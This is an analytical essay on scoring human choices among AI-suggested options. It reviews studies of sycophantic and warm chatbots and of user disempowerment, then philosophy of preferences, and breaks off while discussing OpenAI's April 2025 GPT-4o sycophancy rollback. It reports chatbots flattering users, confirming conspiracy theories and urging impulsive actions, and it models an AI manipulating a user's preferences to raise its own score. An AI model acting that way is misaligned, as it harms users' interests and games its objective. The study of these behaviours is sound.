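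The advantage soon disappears if the person and the algorithm differ in accuracy, and the result depends on which is more accurate. In one example, one of them finds the best of three items 74.2% of the time and the other 66.5% of the time. If the person is more accurate, the pair succeeds 74.3% of the time, barely better than the person alone. If the algorithm is more accurate, the pair succeeds only 71.4% of the time, and it would be better to let the algorithm decide. A more accurate algorithm puts the best item on the shortlist more often, but the person still has to recognize it.

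In the second case, the person's choice raises the average score by 0.29 bits over a blind pick from the shortlist, so she is credited with 0.29 selection bits. But the algorithm's first choice would have scored 0.02 bits more than hers. Whether she helped therefore depends on whether the alternative was a blind pick or the algorithm's first choice.

Experiments suggest that shortlists usually help people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people did three tasks with or without a model's list of likely answers. A fixed-length list mostly made them more accurate, and conformal sets, which are longer when the model is less certain, helped more. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average and their length showed how uncertain the model was. People chose more accurately with conformal sets because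 the list was better, which does not require their own judgment to have improved.

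## Advice from chatbots: what users pick now and what they endorse later

Every task in the shortlist experiments had a right answer, so the researchers could score each choice. Nobody has an answer key for whether to leave a job or how to decline a wedding invitation, so to count selection bits for such a choice we need the person's own preference ordering. The ordering she uses to choose today may differ from the one she would endorse later.

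The direct way to measure that gap would be to have one person rank the same answers twice, once on the spot and once after she has reflected or seen the consequences. Five recent studies come close, but none does exactly this. They use proxies for considered interests: an instruction to keep a certain goal in mind, a later rating, or the researchers' own definition of harm.

### The same pairs of answers under two instructions

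In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat a chatbot as an oracle, meaning an authority on personal questions that have no agreed answer. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular answer would be "do it", while a less oracular one might include facts about PhD programs or encouragement to think it through.

Cheng and colleagues trained four small open models to give fewer oracular answers, using pairs of answers in which the less oracular one counted as better. They then recruited 200 people online, dropped two who failed a check for bots, and randomly assigned the other 198 to one of two groups. Each person saw ten questions, each with an answer from an original model and one from its retrained version. The default group chose the answer they would prefer, while the self-discovery group chose the one that would suit them better if they wanted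 to think the matter through and interpret it for themselves.

The default group picked the retrained model's answer 46% of the time (p = 0.006), and the self-discovery group picked it 53% of the time (p = 0.048). Both p-values are for the difference from an even split, and they are roughly what a test would give if it treated all 990 or so picks in each group as independent. But each person made ten picks, and if people's tastes are consistent across questions, the p-values are too low. This matters most for the 53% result, because its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

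When a person chooses between two answers, the better one scores 1 bit and a random pick averages half a bit, so she can add at most half a selection bit. The instruction she gets changes which answer counts as better, but not this limit.

We can count the bits a person's default pick earns by the ordering she would have had under the self-discovery instruction. If that ordering agrees with her default ordering on 80% of pairs, her default picks average 0.8 bits, which is 0.3 more than blind picks. But the shares of 46% and 53% are compatible with almost any level of agreement, so we can't calculate the actual average from them.

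| How a person's picks under the two instructions are related | Pairs on which they agree | Selection bits of the default pick, by the self-discovery ordering |
|---|---|---|
| As similar as possible | 93% | 0.43 |
| Unrelated | 50% | 0 |
| As different as possible | 1% | −0.49 |

In the top row, the instruction changes 7% of picks, all in favor of the retrained model. In the bottom row, it changes 99% of picks, but 46% move one way and 53% the other, so the totals barely change. The true figure is probably much closer to 7%, because a muddled answer is unattractive under either instruction. But nobody in the experiment chose under both instructions, so we can't tell how many people would have reversed their picks.

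Another problem with treating the self-discovery picks as considered interests is that the instruction supplies a goal the person may not have. She can correctly judge that the retrained model's answer would help her work things out alone and still want, on reflection, to be told what to do. Even with that goal in mind, people picked the original answer 47% of the time. Lower answer quality may partly explain this, since the models whose answers became least oracular also got the lowest scores from a reward model.

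### People looking at their own chat histories

Another part of the same research compares what people did with what they thought of it afterwards. Cheng and colleagues collected past conversations from 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude, a total of 140,834 messages over almost four years. A language model sorted the messages, and each user then saw how often they had asked a chatbot to tell them what to think or do, and how often they had asked for help working something out.

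Before seeing the results, only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Asking the chatbot to make a decision was the most common in the data but came fourth in their own estimates. So asking people what they usually want from a chatbot is not a reliable way to learn their momentary preferences.

After seeing the charts, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less than they would like. When Cheng and colleagues asked how a chatbot should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards support, and 6 leaned towards direction. Their actual requests about work and learning had split almost evenly between direction and support.

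About half of these users therefore endorsed their own behavior, and nearly half did not. The comparison is within each person, but it concerns how much they use chatbots rather than which answers they pick. Someone who thinks she asks chatbots too often may still have picked the best answer every time, so we can't convert her regret into bits.

The participants were also an unusual group, since only 139 of the 932 people who started the survey qualified, and only 52 of those finished. Cheng and colleagues took care not to suggest any harms of AI use, but participants may still have felt uncomfortable seeing a chart of how often they had asked a chatbot what to think. Nineteen participants said they planned to rely less on chatbots for their judgments, but nobody has checked whether they did.

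One participant wrote that they tend to let AI make decisions when they are under stress or facing a big choice, and want to figure things out for themselves once life is back to normal. This person may have a single preference ordering that takes circumstances into account, like the prisoner who wants food at one hour and a book at another. If so, their calm judgment doesn't show that their stressed one was wrong.

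### Chatbots that agree with the user

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of people choosing for themselves. In the study, 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three versions of the same model. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, a neutral one stayed impartial, and a challenging one raised counterarguments. Participants saw them only as models A, B and C.

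When participants were asked which of three models they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. If the models are ranked by each person's preferences at that moment, the person's favorite scores 1.58 bits, which is 0.86 more than a random pick would score on average.

The reasons people gave make it harder to tell what they were choosing. Those who picked the sycophantic model were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. If they had been asked whose advice to follow, the same people might have ranked the models differently, even without time to reflect.

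The longer-term findings come from a separate trial, in which Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 other people to one of the three styles or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, on topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

At the end, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who had talked to the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. When they wanted advice, people in the sycophantic group also favored friends and family over the chatbot by 0.37 points less than people in the neutral group did.

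The sycophantic model did not measurably change how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or how humble they were about their own opinions. Social satisfaction was one of the exploratory measures, so the result for it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Throughout the three weeks, users of the sycophantic model rated it more understanding and more helpful than users of the other two models rated theirs, and they felt more understood over time. If we use later ratings as a proxy for considered interests, the two preference orderings agree here.

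The case against the sycophantic model depends on a side effect that people had no obvious way to link to the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask participants whether feeling understood was worth a drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction, and some would presumably say yes. Because the trial randomly assigned the styles to a different group of people, we also don't know whether those who would choose the sycophantic model are the ones it affects.

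### A month with a friendly or a formal chatbot

Ratings did shift over time in a larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions of a language model. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations or subtracting it. Warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while cold versions were formal and distant. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

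In the first session, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had slowly fallen while those of the cold versions had risen. Users rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month.

The warm style's lead shrank by 62% but did not reverse. Bits depend only on rank, so someone who ranks the two styles by these averages puts the warm one first in both sessions and scores 1 bit each time by choosing it. At the same rate of change, the averages would have been equal after about eleven more sessions, but we can't tell from the trial whether the trend would have continued.

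Later ratings in this trial are also ratings of new conversations, so they don't measure what the user now thinks of the first one. A user can tire of the chatbot and still think the first conversation was good.

Kirk and colleagues used a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. They measured liking by the ratings people gave after each conversation, and wanting by how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over. They then sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed over the month.

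| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Liking and wanting moved in the same direction for about 63% of participants, only about 10 percentage points more than if the two had been unrelated. Liking rose for 59% of participants and wanting for 68%, so the two would have moved together for 53% by chance.

The 23% who wanted more of something they liked less are a problem for the idea of momentary preferences, which treats picks and ratings as signs of the same ordering. If wanting guides what people pick, these people's picks would give one ordering and their ratings another, even without taking their considered interests into account. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version discussed personal and emotional topics and the cold version discussed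 politics, the difference was about one more person for every 11.

The measured outcomes don't settle which style served people better. After a month, users of the warm and cold versions did not differ in emotional or social health, but warm-version users were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. So the warm style's advantage faded if we go by later ratings but lasted if we go by what people said they would seek out.

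### Rating the same answer again two days later

Only one of the five studies had the same person rate the same answer twice. Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to install a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. When one of them finished a chatbot conversation on a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension asked for ratings on five-point scales. If the person later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, the extension showed the conversation again and asked for new ratings.

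The extension recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Rating | Went down | Went up | Stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | 31 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | 48 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | 56 |

Most revisions were unfavorable to the chatbot, but people left their accuracy ratings unchanged two times out of three, and their trust ratings unchanged in 31 of the 71 cases.

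Trust fell by 0.38 points on average, the only statistically significant change in any rating (p = 0.045). The clarity ratings show how little data there is. All 29 changes were downward, which would happen by chance about once in 540 million tries if the changes were independent, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. The test therefore probably compared people rather than conversations, and only a few of the eight people can have changed their clarity ratings.

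The interviews give better reasons to take the revisions seriously. One participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, and a colleague pointed out that the policy was no longer in force. Another asked a chatbot about a school project, then read several papers for it and raised the answer's ratings for relevance and accuracy. In both cases the later judgment was based on better information, which is part of the definition of considered interests.

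Other revisions may have different causes. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice or learned how it turned out. Being asked a second time may make people more critical, and one participant said the repeated questions had made them warier of the chatbot's flattery. Hindsight may also distort the second rating. The study had no comparison group to help separate these effects. Also, 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, where regret matters less than in a friendship.

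Even a real loss of trust doesn't necessarily change a person's preference ordering. If she would now trust every possible answer half a point less, the ranking stays the same and her pick scores the same number of bits. Participants rated only one answer to each question, so their ratings don't show whether the ranking changed.

To find a reversal, we would need second ratings of the options the user turned down. Suppose the woman who declined the wedding invitation rates all four drafts again after her friend has replied. She knows how the friend took the message she sent, but can only guess how the friend would have taken the other three. Her rating of the draft she sent will also tend to fall, even if it was the best of the four, because the option that looks best at the time is often somewhat overrated, as with the highest-scoring draft out of 100.

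### When researchers define the harm

With enough conversations, researchers can look for harm without asking users to reflect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user, by which they meant leading the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

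Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Milder cases were concentrated in personal matters, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms.

The evidence about users' preferences comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations whose text suggested that the harm had actually happened. Among these, the share of thumbs up was well below average for distorted value judgments and actions, but above average for distorted beliefs.

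The high and low ratings belong to different conversations, mostly with different people, and nobody rated the same advice before and after acting on it, so the ratings don't show that people changed their minds once they had acted. Part of the result also comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified harm. A typical sign of a distorted action was a user who came back to say they regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted, and people who say that are unlikely to give a thumbs up. A user who sent such a message and was pleased with it would not count as harmed. The ratings therefore can't be used to estimate what share of people regret acting on a chatbot's advice.

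The people who leave ratings may not be typical either. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that users are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad.

The exception for distorted beliefs shows that later ratings can conflict with researcher-defined harm. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed, and a number of them ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most expressed continued belief, not regret. Their later ratings of the advice were good, but with better information they would presumably have ranked it as terrible. Both orderings count as considered interests.

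Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a training score would favor disempowering answers, as users' ratings do. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 responses to each, and picked the best using a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The share of disempowering answers among those picked barely changed as the number of responses to choose from grew. Picking the best of 32 counts as an average of 4.4 search bits by the scoring model's own ordering, but as almost none, in either direction, by an ordering that ranks answers only by whether they leave the judgment to the user.

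That last ordering is the researchers' own, and users may not share it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a patient who relies on a doctor faces the same potential for disempowerment, because the doctor influences both the treatment and the patient's understanding of it. Whether this harms the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in what she considers her interest. They also allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A woman who lets an AI write her message because she would rather spend the evening with her children might still endorse that choice a year later.

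## Choices that reverse with the framing: momentary preferences or considered interests

People can also reverse a choice within minutes, without learning anything new. Suppose the AI shows the woman two drafts declining the wedding invitation. Draft A is warm and blames a made-up work trip, while draft B is plain and honest. She picks A when the captions say that A spares her friend's feelings and B is rather blunt, but picks B when they say that A invents an excuse and B tells the truth. She reads both drafts in full each time and knows there is no work trip, so the captions give her no new information.

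Alice, the driver who sometimes confuses two routes, has a fixed ordering and misjudges it. With this woman, it is unclear which ordering she would be misjudging. With two drafts, the better one again scores 1 bit and a blind pick averages half a bit, so her selection bits are:

| Her pick | By her ordering under the feelings captions | By her ordering under the honesty captions | By the ordering she shows at the time |
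|---|---|---|---|
| A, under the feelings captions | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, under the honesty captions | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under any single ordering of the two drafts, one of her picks is a mistake. If we instead use the ordering she shows at the time of each choice, both picks get the maximum score, even though they are opposite.

Reversals like this are common. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon than after lunch, regardless of when it would be delivered. The inconsistency looks irrational,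 but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

### The case for momentary preferences

We can score the woman by her momentary preferences using only a record of her picks and the captions she saw, without guessing what she would think in ideal conditions.

Another reason to score a chooser by her momentary preferences is that using a different ordering means claiming to know her interests better than she does. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) argue in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices, whether or not they reveal an underlying aim.

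A cooler judgment may not be a better one, either. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who prefers one option a day in advance and the other when the time comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet set in, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. The choices alone don't show which one to trust.

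### A perfect score for everyone

Inferring the ordering from the pick itself is circular, as described earlier. Even a chooser who tosses a coin between the two drafts would then get the maximum of 0.5 selection bits.

We could test whether someone is choosing by coin toss by repeating the choice and requiring a single ordering to explain every result. If the captions stay the same, a coin-tosser has a 1 in 512 chance of picking the same draft all ten times. But consistency doesn't show good judgment, since someone who always sends whichever draft comes first is also consistent. And if we let the ordering vary with the captions, the position of the drafts and the time of day, we can describe even the coin-tosser as following it.

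*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that more observations would not solve this. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all her biases. Any reward function fits any behavior if we choose a suitable planner, such as one that produces that behavior regardless of the reward function. Three extreme accounts therefore predict the woman's picks perfectly under both sets of captions.

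| Account of the woman | Her pick | Blind pick | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants whatever she picks, and chooses perfectly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She wants nothing, and just acts this way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants whatever she rejects, and always chooses the worst | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The top row is the circular one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure mistakes by regret, the difference in value between the best possible behavior and the person's actual behavior. By that measure, her regret in the top row is zero by construction.

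Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. Given a program for her behavior, a few more lines produce any of the three accounts in the table, so all three are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account would also have to specify how strongly each kind of caption sways her, which probably makes it longer. That last step is an argument, not a proof, but they do prove that reversing both the wants and the planner of a realistic account gives another account of about the same length with the opposite preferences.

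This also limits Yudkowsky's message-length test, since a short description of the woman's behavior could still get her ordering backwards.

In their poker example, two opposite preference orderings lead to the same action. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She might want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. We could try to tell the two apart by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming that she is trying to get what she wants.

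Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. They don't despair over this, because people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. Some are hardly controversial. Infante and colleagues mention customers who buy electricity on an expensive tariff when other suppliers offer exactly the same product for less. We can safely call that a mistake, as we could if the woman sent a draft that misspelled her friend's name. But people have no agreed ranking of warmth against honesty.

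### What she would want if she knew more

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behavior, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He thought it absurd that we should be as obliged to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. But he also held that a person's own wants are the final criterion of what is good for her, so calling something she wants bad for her means that it conflicts with her own deeper preferences.

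Harsanyi's definition easily handles a woman who sends draft A because she wrongly believes that her friend will never find out. It helps less with the captions, because she already knows the relevant facts and it is unclear which captions put her in the better state of mind.

The philosopher Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveler who feels ill longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

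An informed adviser's own preferences may differ from her advice. A version of the woman who knew exactly what her friend would ask could tell the story about the work trip without slipping up, and might choose draft A for herself. But she might advise the actual woman, who could easily contradict herself, to send draft B. Draft A would then score 1 bit by the informed woman's own preferences and 0 bits by her advice.

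Amartya Sen suggested in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people can rank preference orderings as well as options. The woman might prefer to be someone who ranks drafts by honesty rather than warmth, and we would then score her pick by honesty. She could tell us this today, without ideal information. However, Sen meant such rankings to express moral judgments, so the ordering she ranks highest may not be the one that serves her best. Her answer could also depend on how we ask, because even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

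### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. An informed person could compare the lives open to her only if she knew what each is like from the inside, but some experiences depend on ignorance. An Amish man who has never known another way of life experiences his own differently from someone who remembers several others, so an adviser with those memories can't have his experience.

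This objection is serious for ranking whole lives but much weaker for ranking messages. To rank her messages, the woman needs to know whether her friend will find out about the excuse, not what every possible life would feel like. Harsanyi's definition also requires only relevant facts. Giving up full information still doesn't justify ranking by momentary preferences. Sobel's later paper *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of another woman, who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

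Connie Rosati raised a different objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argued that taking in so much information would change a person's character, so the actual woman may have no reason to accept the judgment of the person she would become. Railton's partial reply is that the adviser has to consider what the woman should want as she is now. This reply works only if the adviser still cares about the woman's tastes after ceasing to share them.

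We could largely avoid both objections by using the ordering the woman would have after learning one or two specific facts, such as how her friend replied. The studies of users' later ratings tried to do this. This more modest standard would correct some mistakes without turning her into someone else, though it would leave some pairs of drafts unranked.

### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Many economists treat a choice that depends on framing as an error and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the error. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that no psychological theory explains the complete and consistent preferences this agent is supposed to have.

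They test the idea on Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but perfect knowledge, intelligence, memory and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But if reasoning doesn't settle how to weigh pleasure against health, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front. A perfect reasoner could therefore reverse his choices as Joe does. If we required him to have a complete ranking, he might have to fill the gaps arbitrarily, and nobody could learn from Joe how he would fill them.

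The woman may be in the same position. By reasoning perfectly, she might work out exactly how kind and how honest each draft is and still not know how much kindness would justify a lie.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* gives the best reply: purified preferences don't require a hidden agent. They are the preferences the person would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were made consistent with as little change as possible. For example, if the woman firmly intends never to lie to this friend, preferring draft A conflicts with that intention. Removing the conflict might require changing only that preference.

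This seems right as an account of what "considered" could mean, and it explains why some reversals are mistakes. It won't always give an answer, because several consistent versions of her may be equally close, with some preferring A and others B. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that keep a person's ranking independent of context from those that keep her sovereign over her own choices. With the two drafts we can't keep both, because a single ranking overrules one of her picks, and respecting both picks makes her ranking depend on the captions.

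### Ranking only what she never reverses

There is a third option, which is to leave the two drafts unranked. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, features of a choice that may affect behavior but shouldn't count in judging the result. They then define a strict ranking:

x P* y if y is never chosen when x is available.

One option ranks above another if she never picks the second when the first is available, across every set of options and every ancillary condition that we accept as a guide to her welfare. She picks A under one set of captions and B under the other, so neither ranks above the other. But if she never sends a certain rude draft when A is available, A ranks above that draft.

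Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding what is ancillary by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the option. The captions matter only to the person choosing, and the friend never sees them, so they are ancillary. Hunger affects the experience of eating, so it belongs to the description of the outcome. The prisoner who wanted food at one hour and a book at another therefore hasn't reversed any preference.

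The resulting ranking, P*, never conflicts with an accepted choice, because nothing she would choose from a set ranks below another option in that set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other strict ranking with this property ranks fewer pairs. They also prove that P* has no cycles if we know what she would choose from every finite set. Suppose she picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. Then a ranks above b and b above c, but a and c are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available.

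The ranking also covers careless choosers. Someone who chose by tossing coins would sooner or later pick each draft over every other, so all the drafts would be unranked and she would get no definite score rather than the maximum.

### From a single score to an interval

Suppose the woman sends one of 1,024 equally likely drafts. Ten drafts, including the one she sends, are at least as good as her pick, 300 can't be ranked against it, and the other 714 are worse. If all 300 unranked drafts are in fact worse, the score is

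log₂(1,024/10) = 6.7 bits

and if all 300 are at least as good, it is

log₂(1,024/310) = 1.7 bits.

The score is therefore between 1.7 and 6.7 bits. The midpoint of 4.2 bits is not a good estimate, because the first few unranked drafts that turn out to be better lower the score the most.

| Unranked drafts that are at least as good as the pick | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 4.7 |
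| 150 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 1.7 |

Ten drafts of doubtful rank can change the count by a full bit. Applied literally, Yudkowsky's formula always gives the top of the interval, because it counts only drafts that definitely rank at least as high as the one she chose. The woman would therefore get a higher score for being unable to make up her mind.

The ends of the interval come from complete rankings that agree with everything we know about her preferences, so we must first fill in whatever follows from the known rankings. In the example with a, b and c, any complete ranking that puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c, so a scores exactly 1.58 bits. Treating the order of a and c as unknown would wrongly give an interval of 0.58 to 1.58 bits.

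Selection bits need the same care, because the score of the pick and the average of the shortlist both depend on which complete ranking we use. For the two drafts A and B, her selection bits are between −0.5 and 0.5, so we can't tell whether she helped. A larger shortlist can give a clearer answer. Suppose that only the order of the top two depends on the captions in the first example, where the four drafts scored 3, 4, 5 and 6 bits. The average is 4.5 bits either way, so if she sends one of the top two, she contributes between 0.5 and 1.5 selection bits. That is better than a blind pick would do on average, even though we can't tell whether she sent the best draft.

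Intervals can also be too wide to be useful, because with enough different captions she might reverse her choice on most pairs. Infante and colleagues call the unrefined criterion "rather unhelpful" for this reason. Bernheim and Rangel allow us to discard choices made when someone was confused or manipulated, which lets us rank more pairs. If we discard her picks under the feelings captions, B ranks above A. But we then have to explain why those captions were manipulative and the honesty captions were not.

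The ranking also requires knowing what the woman would choose in situations that never arise. She rarely writes such messages, so most of the ranking would have to come from a theory of how captions affect people like her. This weakens the claim that her choices are easy to observe.

The interval is still the best starting point for scoring a choice that reverses with the framing. If the woman's considered interests clearly favor one draft, because she had a fact wrong or broke a firm intention of her own, we should use them to narrow the interval. Otherwise, a single number would mostly reflect the scorer's views.

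### When the AI's captions change what she wants

So far, the woman's preferences switch back when the captions do. But an AI that writes the captions may change her preferences permanently. Suppose it always shortlists the eight shortest of 1,024 drafts, and she initially ranks drafts by warmth, which is unrelated to length. The AI praises brevity in its captions until she ranks drafts by brevity alone, and she then sends the shortest.

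| Ordering | Random shortlisted draft | Final pick | Search bits | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers before the captions | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Hers after the captions | 8.09 | 10 | 6.65 | 1.91 |

The two of them achieved nothing by her earlier ordering but the maximum gain of 8.56 bits by her later one, even though the AI changed only her preferences and not its shortlist.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can either leave a person alone or override her, so that she acts on preferences it chooses. Three explanations fit her behavior afterwards. She may be fully rational and want something new. She may have lost control of her actions, which by coincidence serve what she now wants. Or she may still have her original preferences, while the machine makes her act against them.

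They define overriding by regret. A machine overrides someone if it puts her in a situation where her behavior scores poorly on the reward function we attribute to her. If the AI had left the woman alone, she would have picked the warmest of the eight drafts, which averages 3.89 bits by her earlier ordering. The captions therefore lowered her result by 2.45 bits.

A machine that is unsure which account is right may still find it worthwhile to override her. Suppose the AI maximizes expected bits and assigns probability ε to her new ordering being the right one. Leaving her alone gives 3.89 bits. Changing her gives 10 bits if the new ordering is right and 1.44 if it isn't, so the AI will change her if

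10ε + 1.44(1 − ε) > 3.89

which holds once ε exceeds about 29%. Scoring by the later ordering alone is the same as setting ε to 1, which gives the AI every reason to change her. This is a strong argument for fixing the ordering before the AI writes any captions.

Some changes are improvements, though. If a caption points out that her friend already knows there is no work trip, the woman may rightly turn against draft A. This brings her momentary preferences closer to her considered interests, which don't change because they already reflected facts she didn't know. The two counts conflict more deeply when the captions change her tastes without adding any information. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their definition doesn't capture self-determination. By their measure, a machine that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her.

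Fixing the ordering in advance isn't always possible either. An AI has to describe the drafts in some way, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at the front, and the woman may have had no view about many of them beforehand. In the example with 300 unranked drafts, her pick scored between 1.7 and 6.7 bits. If the captions persuade her that all 300 are worse than the one she sends, the same message scores 6.7 bits by her new ordering.

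## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: counting by the designer's objective

To fix an ordering before an AI can influence it, a person could use one that the AI's builders have already published. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a description of how its models should behave. The version in force in late April 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was two weeks old when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained what had happened, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account a few days later.

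### From thumbs up to withdrawal

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

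Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged this from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the model. The automated tests also looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether these vague misgivings outweighed the good test results, and it launched the update.

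OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The two accounts emphasize different gaps. In the first, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a gap between users' momentary preferences and something closer to their considered interests. In the second, OpenAI described sycophancy as something the Model Spec "explicitly discourages", which is a gap between the result and the designer's objective. Neither account included figures, so we don't know how many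 people came to dislike answers they had liked at first. The public's first reactions were probably less favorable than the test users', since user feedback was among the things OpenAI was watching when it changed its mind.

### How one new signal can do this

OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its signals, but a simple calculation shows how much they can matter. Suppose a program returns the highest-scoring of 100 answers, and the score is a weighted sum of two signals. One matches the designer's objective exactly, and the other predicts whether the user will give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both signals follow bell curves with the same spread. ChatGPT's training changes the model instead of picking from 100 answers, but the weights matter for the same reason.

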